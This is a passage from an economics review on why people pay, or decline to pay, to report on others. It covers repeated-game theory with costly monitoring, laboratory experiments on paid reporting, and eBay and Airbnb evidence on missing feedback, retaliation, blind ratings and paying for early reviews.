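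The calculation also holds *v* fixed as the group grows, which is often unrealistic for reputation information. Suppose that a warning about a cheat costs 0.1 to produce and saves 10 for whichever member of the community he approaches next. In a community of 10, each member has a one-in-ten chance of being that person, so the warning is worth 1 to each member. The cost is a tenth of that, as in the table, and the community goes without a warning 7.7% of the time. In a community of 100, the warning is worth only 0.1 to each member, which is no more than it costs, so nobody has a reason to produce it, even though it would still save the community 10. The camera buyer also has no reason to report, since her report is worth nothing to her.

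### Making patient players watch each other

Economists have studied a similar problem in repeated games, where the same people meet repeatedly. Under a standard result called the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome, including full cooperation, that gives each player more than the minimum the others could hold them to. They sustain it by threatening to punish anyone who cheats. The usual version of the theorem assumes that everyone sees what everyone else did.

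Suppose instead that watching costs something and nobody can tell who is watching. If everyone expects the others to cooperate, nobody pays to watch, as in Duffy and colleagues' trust game. Cheating would then go unseen and unpunished, so simple strategies such as "cooperate until you see someone cheat" no longer sustain cooperation.

In *Communication in repeated games with costly monitoring* (2003), Ben-Porath and Kahneman proved that if players can make public announcements and are patient enough, they can get close to the best possible outcome even when watching each other is expensive. Their earlier paper, *Communication in Repeated Games with Partial Monitoring* (1996), showed that with public announcements it is enough for at least two others to observe each player.

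*The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs* (Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi, 2004) removed the announcements. Its solution is intricate, but the main idea is to test whether people have been watching. Suppose three fishermen have agreed to limit their catches, and inspecting another man's catch takes an evening.

- Each man usually keeps to the limit but occasionally, at random, takes slightly more, so there is always something to find out. The risk of punishment is just large enough to cancel what he gains from the extra fish.
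- On most days nobody inspects anything. Now and then a public lottery number tells everyone to inspect everyone else.
- After an inspection, a lottery may choose one man to take a test. He must show that he knows what another man caught, by fishing in one way if the other kept to the limit and in a different way if he did not. If he skipped the inspection, he has to guess.
- The third man acts as referee. He gets a rough idea of how the tested man fished, perhaps from the market price, and signals approval or disapproval through his own next catch. The tested man then does slightly better or worse in the long run, depending on the verdict.

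Inspections can be so rare that their average cost per day is close to zero, even if each one is expensive. A higher cost matters only because it requires more patient players. Suzuki and Kimura's observers lost nothing by staying silent, whereas a fisherman who skips an inspection risks failing a test.

The theorem shows only that patient players could sustain cooperation. Never inspecting and always overfishing is also an equilibrium, and the cooperative scheme is so complicated that real people would struggle to follow it. The theorem also assumes a fixed group that plays forever, lottery numbers that everyone can see, and some free but unreliable information about what others did. A village or a cartel might come close to meeting these conditions, but eBay's buyers and sellers in 1999 did not, since most of them traded with each other only once.

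Results for strangers are much more fragile. Takahashi (2010) showed that a large population of randomly paired players can sustain cooperation if each can see a new partner's past behavior. In his equilibrium, players are always indifferent between cooperating and defecting, which makes them willing to reward or punish a partner according to his record. But an indifferent player loses nothing by ignoring the record, so he has no reason to bear a cost to see it. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, points out that even an infinitesimal cost of looking up the record therefore undermines the result.

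Awaya restores cooperation by letting players exchange cheap talk, messages that cost nothing to send. *Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) also relies on cheap talk. In its model, a few players never cooperate, and everyone has many partners but seldom meets the same one twice. Cooperation is impossible without explicit communication, but free messages between partners restore it. Both papers show that communication is valuable, but neither includes the reporting cost that ended cooperation in Suzuki and Kimura's model.

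Patience may not help either when people control their own records. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024), randomly matched players choose whether to disclose information about their own past actions. Players who expect to stay in the community for a very long time almost never cooperate. Those who expect a stay of intermediate length can sustain some cooperation, but only in games where one player's cooperation makes the other's less valuable.

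## Do people pay to report on others in experiments?

In Suzuki and Kimura's model, reporting lowers the reporter's own payoff and brings nothing in return, so natural selection removes reporters. People in laboratory experiments do sometimes pay to report on others, but far fewer report when there is even a tiny fee than when reporting is free.

### What a small price does

In *Endogenous monitoring through voluntary reporting in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, Kamei and Nesterov (2024) divided 360 students at the University of York into groups of eight. In each round, a computer randomly paired the members of each group without telling them who their partners were. Both players in a pair chose whether to cooperate. Two cooperators earned 25 points each, and two defectors earned 10 each. If only one player cooperated, she earned 5 and the defector earned 30. After each round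 there was a 95% chance of another, so a game lasted 20 rounds on average. Most students played six games, each with a new group.

At the end of a round, students could report what their partner had just done. Some could do this for free, while others had to pay one point, worth two-thirds of a penny. In some groups only the partner's next partner saw the report, while in others it went on a record that all later partners could read. A fifth of the students could not report at all.

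| Who saw a report | Price | Share of acts reported | Past acts a partner could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next partner only | Free | 71.7% | 0.68 |
| Next partner only | 1 point | 20.7% | 0.20 |
| All later partners | Free | 77.5% | 15.5 |
| All later partners | 1 point | 28.4% | 5.7 |

The last column is a rough estimate by Kamei and Nesterov. They multiplied the reporting rate by the expected number of later rounds in which a report would be visible. That number is 20 if the report stays on the record, and 0.95 if only the next partner sees it, since the game may end first.

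Charging one point for a report cut the reporting rate by about 50 percentage points in both cases, even though a pair of players gained 30 points by cooperating instead of defecting. Kamei and Nesterov estimate that when reporting was free, at most 10% of students followed a rule of never reporting. When it cost a point, the estimate rose to 53% if only the next partner would see the report and 40% if all later partners would.

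In *Information exchange in laboratory markets*, Hoffmann, Kittel and Larsen (2020) varied the price of reporting more finely. Their 180 participants in Vienna formed markets of three investors and six trustees. In each round, an investor could send up to 10 tokens to a randomly chosen trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount, and the trustee decided how much to return. In half of the markets, the investor could then pay to tell the other two investors what had happened. The price changed at random every round, from nothing to one token in steps of 0.1. A token was worth 10 euro cents.

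Investors shared their experience in 44.1% of possible cases. The estimated curve shows them nearly always sharing when it was free, with a steep drop at the first small price. At one token, they shared only 8.9% of the time. The shape of the curve is less certain than the effect of price, because a logarithmic curve fitted the data only slightly better than a straight line. Varying the price between rounds may also have exaggerated its effect. An investor who wanted to do her part could share in the cheap rounds and stay silent in the expensive ones, which she couldn't do if sharing always cost one token.

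In *Reputation formation in economic transactions*, Abraham, Grimm and colleagues (2016) let players in a similar game pass information to each other privately. Players again used this option heavily when it was free and only moderately when they had to pay.

Paid reporting also declines over repeated rounds, as contributions to a common fund usually do. When reports went on a lasting record, 41.9% of the York students paid to report in the first round of a game, but the average over all rounds was only 28.4%. Free reporting did not decline in this way. In Vienna, an investor's chance of sharing fell by about two percentage points with each round, other things being equal.

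### Records that accumulate

The York students cooperated in 35.2% of their decisions when they could not report. When reporting was free, they cooperated in 49.7% of decisions if only the next partner saw the reports, and in 58.2% if all later partners did. Reports that cost one point did not significantly raise cooperation when only the next partner saw them. They did raise it when all later partners saw them, and by the later games cooperation was about as high as with free reports.

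The lasting record helped mainly because each report was useful for longer. It raised the share of acts that students paid to report only 1.4-fold, from 20.7% to 28.4%, but it kept each report visible about 21 times as long. Records still filled slowly. In the fifth round, when a partner had acted four times, only about one of those acts was on record on average.

The threshold for the donation game, *q* > *c*/*b*, offers a rough check on these results. Whatever the other player does, a York student who cooperates loses 5 points and gives her partner 20, so *c*/*b* is 0.25. If only the next partner sees a report, and players cooperate with anyone they know nothing about, then cooperation requires people to report at least 25% of acts, or 26% after allowing for the chance that the game ends. People easily met this condition when reporting was free, but not when they had to pay for it.

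But some students reported more often than others. Those who had cooperated with a defector paid to report him 38.6% of the time, even when only his next partner would find out. That should have been enough to deter people from exploiting cooperators if the next partner always acted on the report. But Kamei and Nesterov estimate that only 5% of students in these groups based their choices purely on their partner's last reported act. With a lasting record, 31% of students relied on their partner's reputation when reports cost a point, and 49% did when reports were free. The most common rule was to cooperate with anyone who had cooperated in at least half of the reported rounds. A longer record therefore seems to give people more information and make them more willing to use it.

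It is harder to explain why free reports to the next partner raised cooperation substantially, when only 3% of students seem to have relied purely on them. Perhaps people behaved better because they expected a report to matter, like the trustees in Duffy and colleagues' experiment who stayed honest although few investors checked.

*Monitoring institutions in indefinitely repeated games* (Camera and Casari, 2018) found no such benefit. In groups of four, a seller could give up 6 points to give a buyer 12. The buyer could then pay 1 point to add the seller's choice to a record covering the last six rounds. When that seller later became a buyer, the person deciding whether to help him could read the record for free. Participants used this system heavily but cooperated less than groups without it.

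Kamei and Nesterov suggest that the price of reporting may have caused this failure, but that is hard to reconcile with people's heavy use of it. Another possible reason is that helping cost more relative to its benefit in Camera and Casari's game. *c*/*b* was 0.5, so by the simple threshold people needed to know twice as many reputations as in York. Camera and Casari conclude that strangers need other institutions alongside monitoring, such as enforcement.

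### When the reader is a rival

In half of the Vienna markets, the investors competed with each other. After every eighth round, the one who had earned the most received a bonus of €10 and the runner-up received €5, so an investor who warned the others about a dishonest trustee was helping her rivals. Competition made investors about 20 percentage points less likely to share information, in addition to the effect of the price. Hoffmann and colleagues point to a similar result in a laboratory credit market run by Brown and Zehnder, where competing lenders were less willing to share information about borrowers. The effect was smaller when lenders knew less about borrowers and so needed each other's information more.

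When investors could share information and were not competing, trustees returned an extra 26% of the amount invested, and investors sent about two tokens more. With competition, returns were almost as low as in markets without sharing. Trustees never learned whether an investor had reported them, so they must have been reacting to how much sharing they expected. When Hoffmann and colleagues asked them, trustees in competitive markets predicted less sharing.

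In markets without information sharing, competing investors sent about 1.1 tokens more than non-competing investors, presumably because they had to take risks to win a bonus. These larger transfers partly hid the damage done by competition, and trustees gained from them although they had not become more trustworthy. The bonuses also made investors richer, which could have changed their behaviour for reasons unrelated to rivalry, but Hoffmann and colleagues controlled for earnings and bonuses and found that neither significantly affected sharing.

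### Why people pay when they gain nothing

The York students and the Vienna investors had some selfish reason to report, because they could meet the same partner again. A York student had seven possible partners and could expect 19 more rounds, so she would meet the same person again two or three times on average. She would not recognise him, so her own report could warn her if it was still on his record. A Vienna investor met each trustee about four times.

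Kamei and Putterman (2015), in *Reputation Transmission without Benefit to the Reporter*, tested whether people would report on others when they had nothing to gain from it. In their main experiment, 152 students at the University of Michigan each played two games, each with a different partner. If both players cooperated, each earned $10, and if both defected, each earned $5. If only one defected, the defector earned $11 and the cooperator $4. Each student decided at the start whether to cooperate in both games or defect in both. After the first game, students could report their partner's choice to that partner's next opponent, who could then change their own choice. Depending on the session, a report cost nothing, 5 cents, 50 cents or $1.

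When reporting had a price, 58.6% of cooperators who had met a defector paid to report him, but only 8.8% of those who had met another cooperator did. Defectors reported 16.6% of the defectors they met and none of the cooperators.

These percentages come from small samples. Of the 29 cooperators who met a defector, 17 paid to report, compared with 3 of the 34 who met a cooperator. The difference is too large to be luck, but with only 29 people, the true rate for reporting defectors could be from about 40% to 75%. The 2015 working paper concluded that "most" cooperators pay to report a defector, but the published version, Kamei and Putterman (2018), says "many".

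Nearly 90% of cooperators reported a defector when it was free. When reporting had a price, they were not clearly less likely to pay $1 than 5 cents. Kamei and Putterman show how a dislike of inequality could produce this pattern. In the model they use, by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a person loses α dollars' worth of satisfaction for every dollar someone else has more than she has.

Suppose a cooperator has met a defector, so that he earned $11 and she earned $4. If she reports him and his next opponent is a cooperator, that opponent can switch to defecting, and he will earn $5 in the second game instead of $11. If she believes that a share *a* of the others are cooperators, her report lowers his expected earnings by 6*a*. It also costs her the price *r*, which puts her further behind. She therefore reports if

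α(6*a* − *r*) > *r*.

With *a* = 0.7, she will pay 5 cents if α is above about 0.01, and $1 if α is above about 0.31. Fehr and Schmidt estimated that 30% of people have an α of zero and that everyone else has an α of at least 0.5. So about 70% of these cooperators should report at either price. Kamei and Putterman used each student's stated beliefs to calculate that 68.9% of cooperators who met a defector would report him, compared with 13.5% of those who met a cooperator. Both figures are fairly close to the actual reporting rates.

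Emotions probably mattered too. In an extra session, students had to decide, before learning what their partner had done, whether they would pay 50 cents for a report. Only 2 of 11 cooperators chose to report a defector. When students decided after learning their partner's choice, 6 of 9 did so. Anger could explain this difference, which Fehr and Schmidt's model does not obviously predict. Among cooperators who had met a defector, those who reported him said they were angrier and felt more obliged to help his next opponent. They described these feelings after deciding, so some may have been justifying what they had done.

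Reporting was a cheap way to punish defectors. Defectors whose partners had reported them earned an average of $1.25 less in their second game than other defectors, which is more than the most expensive report cost. The reporter also left the punishment itself to someone else.

In the other experiments, people also tended to report bad treatment more than good. Vienna investors were 14.6 percentage points more likely to share information about a trustee who had returned less than they sent, and 9.6 points less likely if he had returned more than one and a half times what they had sent. In the York groups with a lasting record and a one-point price, cooperators reported 56.2% of the defectors they met and 39.2% of the cooperators. Fewer than one in five York defectors, who had less reason to feel wronged, paid to report anyone.

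If people mostly pay to report bad behaviour, the absence of a report is weak evidence that a player is honest. In the Michigan sessions where reporting had a price, 35% of the players whom nobody reported were defectors, compared with 46% of all players.

### Returning the favour

People are also more willing to report if others do. A Vienna investor was 34 percentage points more likely to share information if the other investors had shared in every previous round than if they had never shared. In the York groups where only the next partner saw a paid report, students were 17 points more likely to report in rounds when they had received a report themselves.

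*The Emergence of Social Structure* (Gërxhani, Brandts and Schram, 2010) studied this kind of reciprocity in a laboratory labour market in Amsterdam. Each group had four employers and five workers. Before an employer negotiated privately with a worker, the computer asked the other three employers how often that worker had put in high effort for them. Answering was free in some groups and cost 0.3 francs, or two euro cents, in others. Employers could recognise each other by codes in some groups and were anonymous in others.

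When answering was free, anonymous employers granted 91% of requests and employers with codes granted 94%. When answering cost two cents, the rates were 59% and 52%. Anonymous employers and those with codes seem to have paid for different reasons. The published version, *The emergence of employer information networks in an experimental labor market* (2013), distinguishes an "anonymity network", in which employers supply information for everyone's use, from one based on reciprocity.

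Employers who had codes and had to pay tended to help those who helped them. The correlation between how often one employer answered another's requests and how often the other answered the first's requests was 0.56. In one group, employer A answered every request from B, who had answered 73% of A's, but only 38% of requests from C, who answered only 20% of A's. In the anonymous groups that had to pay, the correlation was 0.31 and only marginally significant. Employers there could not single anyone out, but some groups were more generous overall than others.

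Codes therefore changed who received information without clearly increasing the total shared. Some employers may still have kept sharing only because of reciprocity, but the experiment had just 15 groups in which employers had to pay to answer. Reciprocity can also only work where the same people repeatedly need information from each other, which most buyers on an auction site don't.

### Why the rates differ

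The table compares the price of a report with what a pair of players gained by cooperating. For the Amsterdam experiment, this is the gain when a worker chooses high instead of low effort. The Michigan figures include everyone who could report, whether or not they had met a defector.

| Experiment | Who could receive the information | Price as a share of the pair's gain | Reported when free | Reported at that price |
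|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gërxhani and colleagues | An employer who had asked for it | 1.5% | 91–94% | 52–59% |
| Kamei and Nesterov | The partner's next partner | 3.3% | 71.7% | 20.7% |
| Kamei and Nesterov | All the partner's later partners | 3.3% | 77.5% | 28.4% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Two other investors | 5% | Nearly always (estimated) | 8.9% |
| Kamei and Putterman | The partner's next opponent | 0.5–10% | 64% | 21% |

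Kamei and Putterman's 58.6% covers only cooperators who had met a defector, so it looks much higher than the other rates. Of all the Michigan students who had to pay, 24 out of 116 (21%) reported, almost exactly the rate among York students whose reports reached only the next partner. York students who had cooperated with a defector paid to report him 38.6% or 56.2% of the time, depending on who would see the report. The two experiments agree much better when we compare people who had been treated the same way. They also suggest that selfish benefits explain little of the paid reporting, since only the York students had something to gain.

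Reporting depends less on price than the table might suggest. In the first four rows, people report less as the relative price rises. But the Michigan students reported at similar rates whether reporting cost 5 cents (20%), 50 cents (24%) or $1 (18%). Only the Amsterdam employers were reporting to another employer who had asked for the information and was about to use it, so their high rate may be due to that request as much as to the low price.

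The sharp drop between a free report and a very cheap one is more consistent. It suggests that removing a small charge could increase the supply of reports more than halving a larger one. How many times people had to decide may also matter. The Michigan students chose only once, so we cannot tell whether their willingness to pay would have faded as it did in York and Vienna.

### What the laboratory leaves out

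In the York, Vienna, Michigan and Amsterdam experiments, and in Camera and Casari's, the computer guaranteed that every report was true, and nobody had to judge whether a partner had meant to cheat. Kamei and Nesterov defend this simplification by citing an experiment by Miguel Fonseca and Kim Peters, in which most reports were truthful even though players could lie. That finding is more reassuring about ordinary gossip than about reports between competitors. A Vienna investor who wanted a bonus could only keep quiet about a good trustee, whereas a real business could falsely tell its rivals that he was a cheat.

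The experiments also left out retaliation. A defector in Michigan, unlike the camera seller, could not take revenge on the person who reported him, because they never met again. Fear of revenge might silence people who have just been cheated, who are otherwise the most likely to report.

The stakes were small. Reporting cost at most $1, and a cooperator who met a defector got $6 less than if both had cooperated. Someone who loses $500 may be much angrier, but she may also need an hour to document what happened. We can't tell from these experiments whether the anger or the extra effort would matter more.

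The experiments also can't show how people compare money with time. Kamei and Putterman suggest that some people might happily write reviews in their spare time but refuse to pay even a few cents to post one. If so, the paid conditions underestimate how many people would report online. The free conditions probably overestimate it, because participants were already at a computer that offered the choice after every round. The feedback rate on eBay in 1999 was just over half of transactions, which is between the York students' paid and free rates.

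## How much feedback is missing on real platforms, and does it matter?

eBay buyers rated just over half of their purchases in 1999, and two later studies found higher rates. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, examined auctions of rare coins. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, collected sales from eBay in seven countries and from its Brazilian subsidiary, MercadoLivre. The table shows the share of sales that each side rated.

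| Study | Sales examined | Number of sales | Rated by buyer | Rated by seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resnick and Zeckhauser | eBay, items listed on 20 February 1999 | 36,233 | 51.7% | 60.6% |
| Dellarocas and Wood | eBay, rare coins, April to September 2002 | 51,062 | 67.8% | 77.5% |
| Bolton and colleagues | eBay, seven countries, 2006–07 | About 700,000 | About 70% | About 70% |
| Bolton and colleagues | MercadoLivre, Brazil | 1,958 | 71.1% | 87.9% |

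The rates are not strictly comparable, because Resnick and Zeckhauser counted ratings left within six weeks, while Dellarocas and Wood allowed 90 days. Other samples had much lower rates. Bolton and colleagues cite a study by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu in which buyers rated 40.7% of 1,053 eBay auctions in 2002 and 2003. They put the rate on Amazon's German site at about 41%, based partly on a survey of 91 sellers. On eBay's Chinese site, the rate was 9.3%.

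These figures are about two decades old, and today's rates could be quite different. eBay did not publish how many of a seller's sales received no feedback, so outsiders could learn the rate only by obtaining transaction records.

### Why so many people report

Purely self-interested users would never leave feedback, so eBay's feedback rates are a puzzle. Resnick and Zeckhauser attribute much of the feedback to politeness and compare rating a stranger to waving another driver ahead at an intersection.

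Part of this politeness is an exchange of favours. Resnick and Zeckhauser's counts imply that buyers rated 69% of the sellers who rated them, but only 25% of those who did not. Some of that gap may exist because smooth sales left both sides in a good mood. Dellarocas and Wood tried to separate the two explanations by looking at who rated first and when. They estimate that a satisfied buyer who has not yet left a rating becomes about 3.3 times as likely to do so at any given moment once the seller has rated her positively.

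On the Chinese site, ratings from buyers who had not proved their identity did not count towards a seller's reputation. These buyers rated 3.1% of their purchases, compared with 15.0% for verified buyers. Sellers had little reason to seek ratings from unverified buyers, which may explain the gap, but these buyers may also have been newer to the site and less interested in it.

### What silent buyers think

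About 99% of the ratings that buyers left in 1999 and 2002 were positive, but Dellarocas and Wood conclude that many buyers who left no rating were less happy than those who did. If the silent buyers had been just as happy, their silence would only have made the sample smaller.

The sales in which neither side left feedback show why. Both sides left a positive rating in 28,916 of the coin auctions. In 5,318 the buyer left one and the seller was silent, and in 10,220 the seller left one and the buyer was silent. If all these traders were satisfied and each decided independently whether to leave a rating, the ratio of silent to vocal buyers would be the same whether or not the seller had rated. We would then expect 5,318 × 10,220 / 28,916, or about 1,880, sales with no feedback, but there were 6,026.

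In their simplest model, Dellarocas and Wood attribute the extra silences to dissatisfaction. Each trader has a good, mediocre or bad experience and either reports it truthfully, with a positive, neutral or negative rating, or stays silent. Whether a trader reports depends on his own experience but not on what the other side does. Dellarocas and Wood then estimate the mix of experiences and reporting rates that best fits the observed ratings and silences. For every 1,000 buyers, their estimates imply the following.

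| Buyer's experience | Buyers | Chance of reporting | Ratings left | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 815 | 82.4% | 672 | 143 |
| Mediocre | 174 | 1.7% | 3 | 171 |
| Bad | 11 | 41.1% | 5 | 6 |

About 99% of the ratings were positive, although only 81.5% of the buyers were satisfied. More than half of the buyers who left no rating were disappointed, nearly all of them mildly. Under a more detailed model, which lets traders react to each other's ratings, an estimated 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% very dissatisfied. Not all of this dissatisfaction was the seller's fault, since some buyers had misunderstood how eBay worked.

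These estimates could be too high or too low. Two collectors who trade often might stop rating each other because eBay's score counted each trading partner only once. The models would count some of this silence as dissatisfaction, making the estimates too high. The models also assume that nobody leaves a positive rating after a bad experience, but some people do, which would make the estimates too low. In earlier research on Airbnb, 20% of guests who said privately that they would not recommend their host still gave a favourable public rating. The figure of one dissatisfied buyer in five is therefore rough, but it is surely closer to the truth than one in a hundred.

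### Retaliation as a reporting cost

eBay originally let buyers and sellers rate each other, and published each rating immediately. If the camera buyer complained, the seller could read her complaint and give her a negative rating in return. This could hurt her later, because eBay combined the ratings people received as buyers and as sellers into one score, and about 65% of the traders in one of Bolton and colleagues' datasets had been both.

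The timing of ratings suggests that sellers did retaliate. When both sides left a problematic rating (negative, neutral or later withdrawn), the seller rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who left a negative rating typically did so within a day of the buyer's rating if it was negative, but took about three days if it was positive. A problem that angered both sides, such as a parcel lost in the post, would not explain why sellers so often rated second and so quickly.

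Visible retaliation occurred in less than 1.2% of the sales that both sides rated. But ratings don't show when the threat of retaliation keeps a buyer silent. To detect this effect, Dellarocas and Wood looked at buyers whose sellers had already rated them positively. These buyers were safe from retaliation because each trader could rate a sale only once. The very dissatisfied among them became about 2.5 times as likely to complain. Mildly dissatisfied buyers became about 0.4 times as likely to leave a neutral rating, apparently to return the favour. A seller who rated first could therefore discourage small complaints, but could no longer deter serious ones.

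Resnick and Zeckhauser found that 0.07% of buyers complained after a satisfied seller rated first, compared with 0.81% when the seller waited or stayed silent. Early praise may suppress complaints, but the gap could also arise because sellers who rate promptly pack and ship more carefully.

### Blind and one-sided feedback

Before eBay changed its system in 2007, Bolton and colleagues tested two possible remedies on 192 students in Cologne. In each round, three buyers bid for an item and the winner paid automatically. The seller then chose what quality to deliver, from 0 to 100%, and kept more money by delivering lower quality. Because buyers could not cheat, a negative rating from a seller could only be retaliation or spite.

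Some students used an open system like eBay's, in which a trader could wait for the other's rating before responding. Others used a blind system, in which each side had to rate without seeing the other's rating. A third group used the open system, but buyers could also score the seller's quality on a five-point scale, and the seller could not respond to that score.

| | Open | Blind | Open, with extra buyer ratings |
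|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who rated | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who rated | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Correlation between the two sides' ratings | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Gains from trade, compared with open | – | 16% higher (not significant) | 27% higher |

The blind system produced fewer ratings, but they were more informative. A seller with a feedback score of 10 had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality under the open system and about an 80% chance under either alternative. The feedback rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a reputation system works, because some of the lost ratings would only have returned a compliment.

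Rating cost the Cologne students half a euro cent, and most buyers still paid, while most of the York students who were charged for reports did not. The Cologne fee was smaller relative to the stakes, at about 0.7% of the average possible gain from a sale, and buyers could also hope for a good rating in return.

eBay chose the extra ratings. From spring 2007, buyers could score sellers from 1 to 5 on the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping time and shipping charges. Sellers saw only averages, and only after at least ten ratings, so they could not tell who had scored them badly. Of the buyers who gave the lowest scores under this cover, about 15% still left the seller a positive public rating. They had good reason to be careful. Sellers hit back at 46.8% of buyers who gave the lowest scores and a negative public rating, but at only 0.4% of those who paired the lowest scores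 with a positive one.

Suppose a buyer would pay $10 to keep a negative rating off her record. If sellers respond to nearly half of complaints with a negative rating, a public complaint costs her about $4.70 on average, which is probably far more than the two minutes spent writing it are worth to her. The expected cost may have been even higher for buyers who stayed silent, because people are more likely to complain when they think the seller won't retaliate.

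In 2008 eBay went further and stopped sellers from leaving negative or neutral ratings for buyers. The overall quality of the marketplace then improved. But sellers can no longer warn each other about buyers who don't pay, and nonpayment had been by far their most common complaint in the coin auctions.

Blind feedback has had mixed effects on the number of ratings on other platforms. When RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for jobs, switched from open to blind ratings in 2005, programmers received fewer ratings and their clients received slightly more. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, studied a large experiment in which Airbnb hid some reviews until both guest and host had submitted one, and published others immediately. Hiding reviews led to more reviewing,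 less retaliation and lower ratings.

Fradkin and colleagues suggest that people wrote reviews because they were curious about what the other side had written, or wanted their own review to appear. The Cologne students had no such incentive, because they could see the rating they had received without leaving one. A platform can thus make up for some of the lost exchange of favours by letting people see a review of themselves only after they have written one.

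### Counting silent sales

Dissatisfied buyers also stay silent for reasons other than fear of retaliation. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis reported in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015) that eBay buyers complained to the company much more often than they left negative ratings, even when sellers could no longer retaliate directly.

Nosko and Tadelis proposed using missing feedback to judge sellers, by dividing a seller's positive ratings by all his sales instead of all his ratings. Suppose two sellers have each made 200 sales and received one negative rating. The first has 140 positive ratings and the second has 90. By the usual measure they look almost identical, at 99.3% and 98.9% positive. As a share of all sales, the first scores 70% and the second 45%. This calculation assumes only that silence is more common after bad sales than after good ones, so it doesn't require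 a model of why people stay silent.

They tested the measure by changing eBay's search results for a randomly chosen group of buyers, so that sellers with positive ratings on a higher share of all their sales appeared nearer the top. These buyers were more likely to buy on eBay again. Buyers' failure to leave feedback therefore contained information about quality that ordinary ratings had missed. Platforms also have a selfish reason to collect this information, since a buyer who has a bad experience with one seller may abandon the whole site.

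Dellarocas and Wood argued that eBay should publish how many of each seller's sales received no feedback. That would help buyers, but it would also give sellers more reason to pester customers, satisfied or not, for positive ratings, and a missing rating might no longer be informative. Using the figure only to rank search results reduces this risk. Either way, the measure is unfair to sellers whose customers seldom rate anyone, unless the platform compares them with others in the same trade.

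### The first review and the thousandth

A few hundred missing ratings may hardly matter for a seller who already has hundreds. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) provide some support for this in *Learning from Online Ratings*. They built a model of how buyers learn about sellers and fitted it to eBay's records, allowing for biased ratings. After 25 transactions, the chance of correctly predicting a seller's type exceeds 95%.

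At a feedback rate of 70%, 25 sales produce about 17 ratings. At the Chinese site's rate of 9.3%, a seller would need about 180 sales to get as many. A low rate therefore most harms new and occasional sellers and the people who buy from them. These sellers are a sizeable part of the market. About a quarter of the items in Resnick and Zeckhauser's 1999 sample came from sellers with scores below 20.

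Resnick and Zeckhauser also estimated how a seller's past ratings predict the chance that his next sale will get a neutral or negative rating. Their formula gives a seller with no ratings a 1.91% chance. One positive rating lowers this to 1.34%, a drop of 0.57 percentage points. For a seller with 999 positive ratings, the chance is already below 0.06%, and one more positive rating lowers it by about 0.00003 points. The first rating therefore changes the prediction nearly 20,000 times as much as the thousandth.

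The formula describes how sellers with different records behave, so it doesn't show how an extra rating would affect a given seller. A first review may also matter less than these numbers suggest. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) reports that when Airbnb paid guests to review listings that had no reviews, the extra reviews did not change the number of nights sold.

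If a seller with 100 positive ratings receives his first neutral or negative one, the predicted chance of another rises from 0.18% to 0.31%, more than 100 times the effect of his hundredth positive rating. Yet the missing ratings are mostly complaints, and a seller's first complaint may be the hardest to get. Dellarocas and Wood found that dissatisfied buyers were much more willing to leave a negative rating if the seller already had some.

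A long record can also go out of date, and only fresh reports can reveal when it has. In 1999, neutral and negative ratings made up 0.79% of the feedback for sellers with 200 to 999 positive ratings, but 1.18% for those with 1,000 or more. One very bad seller accounts for part of the difference, but Resnick and Zeckhauser suggest that others may have been exploiting their reputations, much like the opportunistic firm in Liu's model.

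More ratings do not correct a bias. If dissatisfied buyers stay silent, a seller will look almost perfect whether it has 100 ratings or 10,000. This does little harm when the bias is the same for every seller, because buyers can still tell which sellers are better. It does more harm when some sellers are better at scaring buyers out of complaining, because those sellers will then look as good as honest ones.

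Volunteers seem to direct some of their effort where it is most useful. Dellarocas and Wood found that buyers were less likely to rate experienced sellers, however the sale went. They suggest that buyers may be trying to help new sellers, or to warn other buyers early about bad ones.

None of these studies shows how much feedback would be best. That depends on how much each rating helps later buyers and how much effort it takes to write, and platforms observe neither. A feedback rate of 70% could be too low for a new seller and too high for an established one. Half of the items in the 1999 sample came from sellers with scores of 82 or more, whose next buyers learned almost nothing from one more "Great transaction" comment. eBay may well have had too many such ratings and too few complaints.

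## Can paying for feedback increase the supply?

Paying for feedback produces more reviews, but the evidence that it makes reviews more accurate, or helps later buyers choose better, is much weaker. A platform can at least spend its money on reviews of new sellers, which give buyers the most information. But nobody can review a seller who has no customers, so the theory begins with how to get someone to buy from a new seller first.

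### Paying someone to go first

A reviewer spends two minutes writing the review, and she also takes a chance on the seller instead of waiting to see how other buyers fare. In *The Market for Evaluations* (1999), Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser work out how a market could pay people for both.

Suppose Ann and Ben are each thinking of hiring a plumber who has no reviews. He is equally likely to be good or bad, and each would gain 10 from a good plumber and lose 12 from a bad one. Going first is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1 on average. Someone who waits for the other's verdict will hire him only if he is good, which is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average. So both wait and neither learns whether he is good, although one trial would leave them better off by an average of 4 in total. Ben could get Ann to go first by paying her between 1 and 5.

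Even when somebody volunteers, the wrong person may go first. Suppose Ben has a bigger job and stands to gain 40 or lose 20. He will hire the plumber without a review, because that is worth 10 on average. Ann then waits and gets 5, for a total of 15. If Ann went first, the total would be 19, because Ben would gain 20 on average and she would lose 1. She would be worse off, so she will refuse to go first unless somebody pays her. Avery and colleagues compare someone in her position to a king's taster.

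With many customers, a website can act as a broker by working out how many early reviews would be best for the whole group and offering everyone the same payment for going first. Suppose two early reviews are best, and five customers would need payments of at least 1, 2, 4, 7 and 12 to go first instead of waiting. The site offers 4 and announces that two people will accept. The customers who need 1 and 2 accept, and the others do at least as well by waiting. The site has to know the spread of these amounts, but not which customer needs which. It announces the number of early reviewers because waiting is worth more when more people go first.

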